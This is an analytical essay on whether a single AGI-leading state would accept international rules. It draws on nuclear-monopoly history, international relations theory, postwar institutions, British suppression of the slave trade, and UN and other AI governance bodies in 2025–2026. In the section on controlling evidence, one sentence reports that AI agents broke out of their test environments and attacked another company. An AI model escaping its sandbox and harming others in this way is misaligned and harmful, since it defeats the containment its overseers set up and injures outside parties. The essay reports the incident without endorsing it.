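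The hardest test came in June 1948, when Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had struck Hiroshima, though these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not lift the blockade until May 1949, after an airlift had kept the city supplied through the winter and a Western counter-embargo had hurt the Soviet zone of Germany. The bomb may still have deterred escalation, since Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the transport planes, which would have risked war with a nuclear power.

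Most historians of the period conclude that the American nuclear monopoly gave Washington little bargaining power. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, came to that view in *Danger and Survival* (1988). David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), finds that it made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to appear frightened. Marc Trachtenberg sees a larger effect in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), arguing that the bomb allowed the Western powers to go ahead with a West German state despite the strength of the Soviet army. These judgements are compatible, since the monopoly helped the United States protect and organise its own half of Europe but did not make the Soviet Union give up the other half.

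AGI would give the leading state advantages that the early atomic bomb did not. Unlike thirteen bombs, it could raise economic output, run cyberattacks and design better versions of itself, and a state could use it every day without starting a war. The early bomb is therefore poor evidence about how an AGI lead would affect growth or trade, but better evidence about how states would respond to threats. A government that believes its survival or prestige is at stake may refuse to yield to a much stronger one, especially if it expects to catch up.

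American officials also misjudged how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Shortly before the Soviet test in 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. The bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design, which Soviet spies had obtained. The Soviets still had to mine uranium and build reactors to use the stolen plans, whereas a rival that stole the weights of an AGI model would need only enough chips to run it.

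## When a dominant state accepts international rules

A single AGI power might use its leverage to make demands of one government after another, but it might also write general rules, found organisations and sometimes obey decisions it dislikes, as earlier leading states did. Scholars of international relations explain that behaviour in several ways, but every explanation depends on circumstances that AGI could change, such as how much the leading state needs from other states and how hard it is to compel them.

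### Who pays for order

Charles Kindleberger, an economic historian, argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because no country took responsibility for stabilising the world economy. This required keeping a market open for goods that nobody else would buy, continuing to lend abroad during downturns, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but was no longer able to by 1929, and the United States was unwilling to take over.

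Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, describes the "theory of hegemonic stability" as the view that strong international regimes (agreed rules and procedures for an area such as trade or money) develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. Supporters rely heavily on monetary history. As *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* recounts, they credit British dominance for the nineteenth-century gold standard and American dominance for the exchange-rate system that lasted until 1971, and they blame the turmoil between the world wars on the lack of a dominant power. These are only three cases, and so much else changed between them that the pattern proves little by itself.

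Robert Gilpin put more weight on force, arguing in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that the winner of a great war sets rules that suit it and keeps other states in line with rewards and threats, helped by its prestige. In his account, power then gradually shifts towards other states until the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and a new war decides who sets the next rules.

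Kindleberger's version depends on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, so each state hopes that another will pay. A leader supplies the good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, or sB > C, where s is the leader's share, B the total benefit and C the cost. Suppose a pandemic warning system would bring the world benefits worth 100 and cost 30. A state that receives 26% of the benefit would gain 26 and pay 30, so it will not build the system alone. A state that receives 50% would come out 20 ahead even if nobody else contributed.

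This supply condition is a simplification, since governments cannot measure such benefits precisely and the leader may refuse to contribute out of annoyance at states that don't. But it explains why size matters. If its share of the benefit followed its share of output, the state in the earlier growth example would cross the 30% threshold as AI helped it grow from 26% of world output to about a third in ten years.

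Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separates a benevolent strand of the theory, in which the leader pays and everyone gains, from a coercive strand, in which the leader makes others contribute. Both strands assume that the issue is a public good and that smaller states cannot organise themselves to supply it. Often neither assumption holds. A leader can shut particular countries out of its market, so market access is not a public good. And if three states each receive 20% of the benefit from the warning system, they can split the cost and each gain 20 for a payment of 10. Snidal therefore thinks the decline of a dominant state may even improve matters, because others begin to share both the costs and the decisions.

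Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international regimes are hard to create but easier to keep, because they give governments information about one another, expose cheating and save them from renegotiating everything. Rules that a dominant state helped create may therefore survive its decline. A dominant state that understands this has a reason to create them while it is strong.

### Strategic restraint

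Hegemonic stability theory explains why a leader might provide international order, but a leader could do that without accepting limits on itself. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why it would accept them. He starts with the aftermath of a major war, when the winner suddenly has far more power than before. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary advantage into an order they willingly support. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

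A dominant state that accepts international rules is practising strategic restraint, which means limiting its own power so that others accept its lead. It joins institutions that constrain when and how it can use its strength. In exchange, weaker states commit to arrangements that favour the leader and may still favour it after it has declined. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. The loser of an election can accept defeat because the winner's powers are limited and there will be another election. Institutions that similarly limit the "returns to power", or what a state can gain from being strong, make it safer for weak states to live with a strong one.

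Ikenberry expects this bargain to be more likely when the gap in power is large and when the states involved are democracies. A large gap lets the leader give up short-term gains and makes weaker states eager for protection from the leader. Democratic governments find it harder to back out of commitments. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, adds that foreign governments can see how Washington makes its decisions and lobby to influence them.

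The same 2005 essay contains evidence that a larger gap in power does not always lead to more restraint, so a single AGI power may not restrain itself more than earlier dominant states did. After 1945 the United States was even more dominant in East Asia than in Western Europe, yet it bound itself less there. It wanted Europe to unite, resist communism and absorb a rebuilt Germany, and could not achieve this by force, so it bargained and accepted a multilateral alliance. It wanted less from East Asia, where it made separate pacts with each country, an arrangement Ikenberry calls "hub and spoke". East Asia also lacked a group of roughly equal states that could easily form an alliance, so American preferences were not the only cause. Still, the comparison suggests that a dominant state limits itself when it wants something that it cannot easily take.

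In a simple model, a dominant state accepts international rules if it would lose less by following them (R) than by enforcing its will without consent (E), or R < E. Suppose following the rules would mean giving up advantages worth 10, while getting the same cooperation through threats, bribes and policing would take resources worth 25. The state would accept the rules. If AI reduced E from 25 to 5, the state would do better to refuse them.

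This restraint condition is also a simplification. It treats the state as one decision-maker, ignores what the rules might be worth later, and assumes that enforcement would work if the leader accepted the cost. The two costs also affect each other, because a leader that abandons the rules may meet resistance that raises the cost of enforcing anything.

### Rules that weaker states cannot refuse

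Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that many signatures on a treaty may not be evidence that its members expected to gain from it. Some states have "go-it-alone power," which means they can set up a new arrangement that benefits them even if others stay out. Doing so removes the situation that the others preferred.

Suppose a dominant state and a smaller state each get a payoff of 10 from existing arrangements. The dominant state then forms a trading club with a third country, raising the dominant state's payoff to 15. Business moves into the club, so the smaller state would now get 4 outside it and 7 inside. The smaller state joins voluntarily, without being threatened, because 7 is better than 4, but it would rather have kept its original 10, and no vote inside the club can restore what it lost.

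Gruber applied this reasoning to European monetary union and to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had a free trade agreement in the late 1980s, Mexico risked losing investment to Canada, and Gruber argued that its leaders chose to join a bloc they would have preferred not to exist. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insight into why states join bodies that balance-of-power theory implies they should avoid, but did not accept that it explained why institutions had multiplied and balancing had declined. That reservation seems right, because go-it-alone power can explain why reluctant states join institutions, and many states join because they want them.

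A dominant state can also benefit from its outside option, which is what it can get by staying out of an agreement or leaving it. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses game theory to study a superpower that bargains with veto-holding states but can also act without them, alone or with an ally. Because it can, the other states accept agreements they would otherwise veto, though usually not the agreement the superpower likes best.

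A simplified version shows why. Let policies run from 0 to 10, where 0 is the present situation, which the veto-holder prefers, and 10 is what the superpower wants. If nobody can act without the Security Council, the veto-holder blocks every change. Suppose instead that the superpower could impose 10 by itself but would lose the equivalent of 2 points by acting alone. It would accept any agreement at 8 or above, and the veto-holder would prefer 8 or 9 to 10, so they could make a deal. If AI reduced that loss to half a point, the deal would have to lie between 9.5 and 10. The Council might still pass resolutions, but its other members would have almost no influence over their content.

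Voeten adds that if other states doubt the superpower would act alone, they may demand too much, and it may then act alone even though everyone would have preferred an agreement. Other states would be especially likely to make this mistake about a superpower whose military AI is secret.

A superpower that can act alone may still want the Council's approval because of what it signals to other countries. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that approval from a body whose members have diverse interests informs foreign leaders and their publics about the coercing state's intentions and the consequences of its policy. This information affects how much international support the state receives. On this view, AI that made wars easier to win would do little to reassure other countries about the winner's intentions, so the dominant state might still find the Council useful.

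### The settlement of 1944 to 1951

The United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) and several Asian alliances between 1944 and 1951. Ikenberry writes that no state had ever been so dominant after so great a war, or had tried to build so much of its order into institutions. He also notes that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, and the founding documents support this.

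In July 1944, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods to design a monetary system. Britain's negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, had proposed an international clearing union that would let countries with trade deficits borrow up to $26 billion and would press countries with surpluses to adjust. The United States was the main surplus country and might have had to supply about $23 billion of that credit. The Americans insisted on a smaller fund, the International Monetary Fund, with $8.8 billion, of which they would provide $2.75 billion. Votes depended mainly on contributions, and amendments needed four-fifths of the voting power, so the United States could block them.

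Under the Bretton Woods system, the United States accepted one substantial obligation, to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. By 1971 foreign claims on American gold far exceeded the stock, and that August President Nixon ended the sales without asking the International Monetary Fund's permission. The postwar plan also included an International Trade Organization, which was never created because Congress would not approve it.

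The United Nations Charter of 1945 protected the great powers more openly. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any substantive decision, and amendments to the Charter take effect only if all five ratify them. At San Francisco, Australia led the smaller states in trying to exclude the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. They lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions, after the great powers made clear that there would be no Charter without the veto. This looks like go-it-alone power, since the smaller states had to choose between an unequal organisation and none. The veto also satisfied the United States Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations a generation earlier but approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

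NATO, founded in April 1949, committed the United States more deeply, but Article 5 of its treaty requires each member to take only such action "as it deems necessary" when another is attacked. American troops in Europe, and later the sharing of nuclear weapons, made the commitment firmer than the treaty's wording alone.

Both simple conditions fit this settlement reasonably well. The American share of the gains from a recovering world economy was large enough to justify paying for much of the recovery. The rules constrained the United States little, because American officials had drafted most of them, and enforcement would have been expensive. The United States had reduced its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, and it needed European bases, trading partners and political support.

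The Soviet threat may also explain why the United States accepted international rules. The dates help to test this explanation, because American planners designed Bretton Woods and the UN Charter before the Cold War and NATO after it had begun. Ikenberry believes that the United States and Europe would probably have formed some security relationship without a Soviet enemy, though a less formal and less intense one. The institutions that the United States proposed while it faced no clear rival gave it a veto or weighted votes. It made its most serious military promise, NATO, only when it needed allies against another power. A single AGI power might not need allies in this way, so it might have less reason to make a similar promise.

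The settlement also allowed other countries to catch up economically. *Crisis of the Old Order* notes that Japan and West Germany, defeated enemies in 1945, became the world's second- and third-largest economies within this American-led order. The United States encouraged their growth, partly because prosperous allies were more useful against the Soviet Union than poor ones. A state trying to outgrow everyone else would have had to prevent it.

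### American primacy after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the common enemy and left the United States with a larger lead over its nearest rival than any state had enjoyed for three centuries. Many realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, expected NATO to weaken and Germany and Japan to begin balancing against America, but neither happened. Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, attributes this to the binding effect of institutions, whereas William Wohlforth thought the American lead was too large to balance. Both accounts predict that states would not balance against America, so the absence of balancing cannot show which is right.

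American conduct varied widely in these years. In 1995 the United States joined the new World Trade Organization (WTO), whose judgements take effect unless every member, including the winner of the case, agrees to reject them. It lost cases and sometimes complied. In December 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on steel after a WTO ruling against them and a European threat of retaliation. This is among the clearest examples of a dominant state accepting decisions it could not veto.

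But the WTO also owed its wide membership to go-it-alone power. Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) describes how the United States and the European Community closed the negotiations by joining the new organisation and withdrawing from the 1947 trade agreement. This ended their duty to keep their markets open to countries that did not join. Developing countries that disliked the new patent rules could accept them or lose guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. Later the United States turned against the system it had built, blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals court until, in December 2019, the court had too few judges to hear new cases.

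As NATO enlarged, the United States showed restraint towards some states and put pressure on another, Russia. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, and the United States extended its promise of defence to all of them. Russia objected to the enlargement, and a 1997 agreement gave it a forum for consultation with the alliance but no veto over new members.

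The United States refused other rules altogether. It wanted the Security Council, where it had a veto, to control prosecutions by the International Criminal Court. In July 1998 most governments rejected that idea and adopted the court's statute by 120 votes to 7, with the United States among the seven. President Clinton signed it in 2000, on the last day for signatures, but didn't send it to the Senate, and Bush disowned the signature in 2002. Ikenberry describes how the Bush administration then negotiated bilateral deals with dozens of countries to get around the court. Clinton also signed the Kyoto Protocol on climate change but never sought ratification, and Bush rejected it in 2001. The Senate had already resolved in 1997, by 95 votes to none, that it would oppose a treaty that harmed the American economy or exempted developing countries.

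The United States was about as powerful when it rejected the Kyoto Protocol as when it joined the WTO, so power alone cannot explain why it refused one and accepted the other. Its expected gains and losses from the rules explain more. American exporters wanted the WTO, while Kyoto would have required cuts in energy use. The United States also stayed out of the International Criminal Court, which might have tried American soldiers. It could weaken the court and the protocol by staying out, but it could not prevent them, because most other governments went ahead.

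The United States used its outside option in Iraq in 2003. In November 2002 the Security Council had unanimously demanded that Iraq accept tougher weapons inspections, when everyone knew that Washington might invade regardless. Voeten's model would predict such a vote. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a further resolution, and the invasion began within days. Turkey's parliament had already failed to approve the passage of American troops, so the planned northern front never opened. Ikenberry points out that Washington then had to bargain for help with each government separately and could not draw on the troops of the main NATO allies.

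In the Gulf War of 1991, by contrast, the Council had authorised force. That war cost about $61 billion, of which other governments paid roughly $54 billion. The Congressional Research Service put American spending on the later war in Iraq at $815 billion by 2014, and allies covered very little of it. The Council's approval explains only part of this gap, because the wars also differed greatly in length and purpose. Still, governments that refused to help in 2003 often cited the lack of approval, and Turkey's refusal shows how a weaker state could make it harder for a dominant state to act alone by withholding a route and bases.

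More generally, Ikenberry argues that unipolarity improves a dominant state's bargaining position, because it loses less than others when talks fail and weaker states have no rival bloc to join. But once the common enemy has gone, some of those states no longer need its protection, and they begin to question its right to make rules. Elected leaders may even gain votes by defying it.

### Britain and the slave trade

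Britain had the strongest navy in the world in the nineteenth century, and it tried for more than fifty years to stop other countries' ships from carrying slaves. It had banned its own slave trade in 1807. While Britain was at war with Napoleon, its navy had the legal right to search foreign ships, but that right ended with the war. In 1817 a British judge, Sir William Scott, held in the case of the French ship *Le Louis* that the navy could not search foreign vessels in peacetime unless a treaty allowed it, so Britain had to seek other countries' consent.

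Britain obtained the right to search foreign ships for slaves through bilateral treaties. It paid Spain £400,000 and Portugal £300,000, and the rights of search were formally reciprocal, although the Royal Navy did most of the searching. Several treaties set up mixed courts, where British and foreign judges together decided whether a seizure was lawful and could make British captors pay for mistakes. According to Jenny Martinez's *The Slave Trade and the Origins of International Human Rights Law* (2012), the courts heard more than 600 cases and freed nearly 80,000 people.

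Stronger countries resisted. Americans remembered how British officers had taken sailors off their ships before the War of 1812, and the United States refused a mutual right of search until 1862, when the Civil War had changed its politics. Many slavers flew the American flag for protection. Britain complained and negotiated but was unwilling to risk a war.

Britain was less patient with weaker countries. When Portugal refused a stricter treaty, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to seize Portuguese slave ships anyway, and Portugal signed in 1842. In March 1845 Brazil let the British right of search lapse. Britain replied in August with the Aberdeen Act, which let British admiralty courts try Brazilian slave ships on the ground that a treaty of 1826 had classed slave trading by Brazilians as piracy. Brazil protested that one country's parliament could not give itself jurisdiction over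 another's ships.

In 1850 British warships went further and seized vessels inside Brazilian ports and coastal waters. Brazil passed an effective law against the slave trade that September. According to Leslie Bethell's *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade* (1970), slave imports fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. Other historians, including Jeffrey Needell, give more credit to Brazilian statesmen and to fear of slave revolts. The timing strongly suggests that British force mattered, but the Brazilian government still had to enforce the law on land, where the Royal Navy could not.

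The campaign fits the restraint condition when the condition is applied to each country separately. Coercing the United States would have harmed Britain a great deal, while coercing Brazil did it little harm, so Britain waited for American consent but acted without Brazil's. The condition is less helpful in explaining why Britain undertook the campaign at all. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that suppressing the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years, and that some 5,000 British lives were lost. They trace the campaign to domestic politics, especially the influence of religious Dissenters, whose support governments needed. A dominant state may accept heavy losses for a rule its citizens care about, and may break other rules to enforce it.

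### What AGI would change

In all three precedents, the leader needed things that other countries had. AGI could reduce that need, most obviously for labour, since AI systems and robots might do work now done by immigrants or by workers abroad. Autonomous ships and aircraft with longer range might make a refusal like Turkey's matter less. Markets are harder to replace, because companies with more to sell still want customers. For now, a leader would also need Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. By Ikenberry's reasoning about Europe and East Asia, a leader should become less willing to bargain as these needs disappear, and it might stop being willing to bargain with some countries decades before others.

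Enforcement would probably become cheaper, but some kinds more than others. AI can monitor shipping, financial transfers and communications far more cheaply than officials can, and a modern equivalent of the Aberdeen Act would need fewer crews. Occupying a hostile country is harder and more expensive. The United States spent an estimated $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, against an opponent with a tiny fraction of its wealth, and the Taliban were back in power when it left in 2021. AGI might make occupation easier if machines could police the population and a government were willing to use them that way. Enforcing rules against a nuclear-armed state would remain dangerous unless AI also undermined deterrence.

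Expectations about the future could matter more than either of these. A leader that expects to decline can use rules as insurance, because they will restrain its successors too. If F is the value of that later protection, the restraint condition becomes R < E + F. With restraint (R) at 10 and enforcement (E) at only 5, the leader would still accept the rules if F were 8. A leader that believed its advantage was permanent would set F at zero and refuse.

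Weaker states have the opposite incentives. Ikenberry points out that they might get a better deal by waiting if they expect the leader to decline. If they expect its lead to grow, as it would after a sustained intelligence explosion, they should want to sign early, when the leader has most reason to delay. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve could make a bargain easier, because a leader that fears its rivals will catch up and rivals that fear they never will would both prefer an agreement now.

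AGI's effect on legitimacy is harder to predict. A government that controlled the world's most powerful technology would arouse more suspicion abroad than the United States did in 2003, which should make foreign approval more valuable. But approval is worth less to a state that needs no bases, troops or money from the countries that might give it. At home, voters and courts can demand restraint, as the Dissenters and Sir William Scott did in Britain, and legislatures can oppose it, as the US Senate did over Kyoto. A government that could run its economy and army with obedient AI systems would depend less on any of these groups.

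These changes push the two simple conditions in opposite directions. A state that gains a larger share of the world economy becomes more willing to pay for public goods by itself. If its enforcement costs also fall, it becomes less willing to accept limits. A leading state that captured 50% of the benefit from the pandemic warning system would build it without help, and with enforcement costs of 5 it would have no reason to let other governments vote on how to run it. Many countries could be healthier and richer under such a power but have less say over their own affairs.

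### Would a single AGI power bind itself?

The strongest argument that a dominant state would accept international rules is that it couldn't be sure its lead would last, its AGI systems would stay under control, or it had found every way a desperate rival could retaliate. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, which shows that a government can misjudge how long a monopoly will last. Rules would give the dominant state valuable protection if things went wrong, and it would give up little by accepting them because it could write them to suit itself, as the United States did at Bretton Woods. If it were very rich, it could also concede a little more. Ikenberry adds that general rules are more efficient than separate bargains with nearly two hundred governments, and that rules in force when new powers rise can protect the old leader's interests. If the leader is a democracy,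 its companies, courts and legislators may also want international limits on what their own executive can do with AGI.

The strongest argument that a dominant AGI power would not accept international rules rests on a lead that widens by itself. Such a state would need little from others, could enforce its wishes easily and would not expect to decline, so all the usual reasons for restraint would disappear together. General rules might also lose their advantage in efficiency, since automated negotiators could handle two hundred separate bargains with little effort. And if the state could break any rule without suffering for it, others would have no reason to offer much in exchange for its signature. The United States was far from all-powerful when Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, or when it later disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking appointments, yet it still abandoned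 or undermined these important commitments when they no longer suited it.

Recent American policy offers some support for this pessimism. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) records that in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to create no new federal body to regulate AI and to keep state laws from obstructing a strategy of "global AI dominance". In May President Trump put off signing an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was "leading everybody" and he did not want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. These were domestic rules, and the United States led by only months. But the president treated being ahead as a reason to avoid limits, and a larger lead would make avoiding them more tempting. Ferguson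 also cites a poll in which 76% of Americans wanted AI regulated, so the public may not agree with the president.

The optimistic case seems stronger if the lead is short or the leading state depends on foreign suppliers, while the pessimistic case seems stronger if the lead lasts and keeps growing. Between these extremes, Britain's behaviour is probably the best guide. A single AGI power would have good reason to make real concessions to nuclear-armed states and to countries that control parts of its supply chain, and to give other countries rules that it could ignore. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor control over part of the supply chain would do best to seek binding terms before the lead is secure, while the future leader still needs its consent.

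## The United Nations and other AI bodies beside a dominant power

A country that wanted binding terms from a future AGI power would need somewhere to negotiate them. Several international bodies now deal with AI, but most can only advise. The Security Council can give orders, though any permanent member can veto them. A Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it, except in matters of defence. No international body has inspectors who may enter an AI laboratory.

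### What the existing bodies can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, they are to publish an annual assessment that synthesises and analyses existing research. That task gives them no power to test models or demand data from companies. The co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies when they presented the panel's first report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that they declined because recommendations would politicise the evidence.

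The Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share practices, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, so it too can only advise. Its first session met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The session produced a non-binding summary by its two co-chairs, who noted calls for more computing power, data and skills in developing countries. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but its mandate does not yet extend beyond that session.

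The Security Council has far more legal power. It can impose sanctions, authorise force and order inspections, as it did in Iraq, if nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member uses its veto. France convened a Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. The Council had discussed AI in each of the three previous years, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this meeting as its first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

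The heads of three AI companies addressed the meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common standards for testing models, according to FinanzNachrichten's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, worried more about the gap in power between a few countries and the rest. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that no person, company or country should use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). The meeting was a briefing, so the members adopted no rules.

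The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires its parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties have more freedom in how they deal with other companies. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. Parties report to one another and set up their own oversight. Although the convention can bind governments, one could build AGI as a defence programme without breaking it. The United States signed in 2024, but the main obligations do not bind it unless it ratifies the convention.

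The AI summits impose no legal duties. Britain held the first in 2023, and South Korea, France and India have held others since. The United States and China signed the first summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but the United States and Britain refused to sign the French one in 2025. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds that states keep the deciding role in such forums even when companies and civil society take part, and that the forums produce soft law, or non-binding commitments.

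China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the newest body. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The list does not include inspections or penalties. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

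Experts at a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They were right that no Western government had joined, but they seem to have been wrong that it had few African participants, since Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts ten African states among the founders.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, and he repeated this at the summit in India in February.

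Kratsios returned to the Security Council in September 2026 and rejected "a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports. By "superintelligence" he meant AI in general. President Trump had announced the day before that he wanted the new word because "artificial" sounded fake, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios argued that the United States, as the leader, had already taken steps to keep development safe, so there was no reason to constrain it with new global structures. He said other countries should pass their own laws.

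The United States is less opposed to international rules when it writes them. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that an American executive order of July 2025 aims to have the world adopt American technologies, standards and governance models. The administration's AI Action Plan also promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, which suggests that the administration thinks those bodies matter.

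China's official position is friendlier to the UN. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). In Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars and called for AI to stay under human control. He also objected to governments stretching the idea of national security, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). That objection fits China's interest in buying the advanced chips that the United States refuses to sell it. None of these proposals would let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

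### Going around the bodies

A powerful state can ignore advisory bodies with little consequence. The United States voted against the panel, sent an adviser from the White House science office to Geneva, and carried on with its own policy. If another government tried to turn the panel's findings into binding orders through the Security Council, an American or Chinese AGI power could veto them. The General Assembly has no veto, but on a matter like this it can only make recommendations.

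A dominant power could also put pressure on the UN by withholding money. The UN charges the United States 22% of its regular budget and China about 20%. Under Article 19 of its Charter, a country loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least two full years of contributions. The United States could therefore withhold almost two years of dues, or about 44% of one year's regular budget, and still vote. Even without that vote, it would keep its veto in the Security Council. However, withholding dues is a clumsy way to stop a panel of 40 experts, because it also hurts programmes the dominant power may like, and other governments could easily pay for the panel themselves.

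A leader could do more damage to the UN's role by giving governments what they hoped to get from the UN. Most of them ranked capacity first, and an AGI power could offer it directly. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes how the American export programme that Kratsios presented in India already includes financing through the World Bank. The programme also includes a new corps of volunteers to help foreign governments use AI. A government that can get models, finance and training from the United States has less reason to annoy it by demanding global controls in Geneva.

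### Controlling evidence and standards

A leading power might find it more useful to stay in these bodies and influence what they know. The panel relies on others' research. Its first report gave the same American and Chinese shares of supercomputer power that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had published a year earlier. Outsiders can estimate such shares because data centres are large and chip sales leave records, but they cannot estimate what an unreleased model can do unless its developer lets them test it.

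Governments that host frontier developers have better access to AI models. The voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 let federal agencies see some models early, with the models chosen through a classified process. The American standards institute also has evaluation agreements with five leading developers. The UN panel has no comparable arrangements. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that outsiders know little about how the labs manage risks internally beyond what the labs choose to publish.

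An AGI power could exploit this without falsifying anything. It could publish reassuring test results, keep alarming ones secret, and admit only foreign scientists who accepted its conditions. Experts who depended on that access might hesitate to criticise the power that granted it. Most of the people who best understand the leading models would also work for that power's companies, and international bodies already want such people. The AI for Good Global Commission, which a UN agency helped to launch in July 2026, includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic as well as heads of state.

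A leader could not hide everything. In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack itself. When an accident harms someone outside the leader's control, the victim can report it, but a dangerous result that never leaves a government laboratory might stay unknown for years.

Technical standards offer another route. They specify, for example, how developers test a model or how AI agents identify themselves to one another. They are usually voluntary, but WTO rules generally require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard that suits one country's companies can end up in other countries' laws. Both governments seem to understand this, since WAICO lists harmonising standards among its functions and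 the American export order seeks worldwide adoption of American standards. If most countries ran a single AGI power's systems, its formats could become the standard before any committee voted, leaving the remaining countries little choice but to adopt them.

### Asking for approval

If a dominant power takes control of an international body, the body becomes less useful for winning other countries' consent. If Thompson is right that the Security Council's approval reassures other countries because its members have diverse interests, approval from a panel or organisation that the dominant power visibly controlled would reassure almost nobody. A dominant power that wanted consent would have to accept some risk that the body would refuse its approval.

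The Security Council could be valuable to an AGI power because it can impose rules on every state. In 2004, at American urging, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The 176 UN members without a seat on the Council at the time had no vote on it. An AGI power could propose a similar resolution obliging all states to guard model weights and stop unauthorised training of powerful models. The Council could adopt Amodei's narrower ban on biological weapons in the same way. The rule on weights and training might well make the world safer, and it would also protect the AGI power's monopoly.

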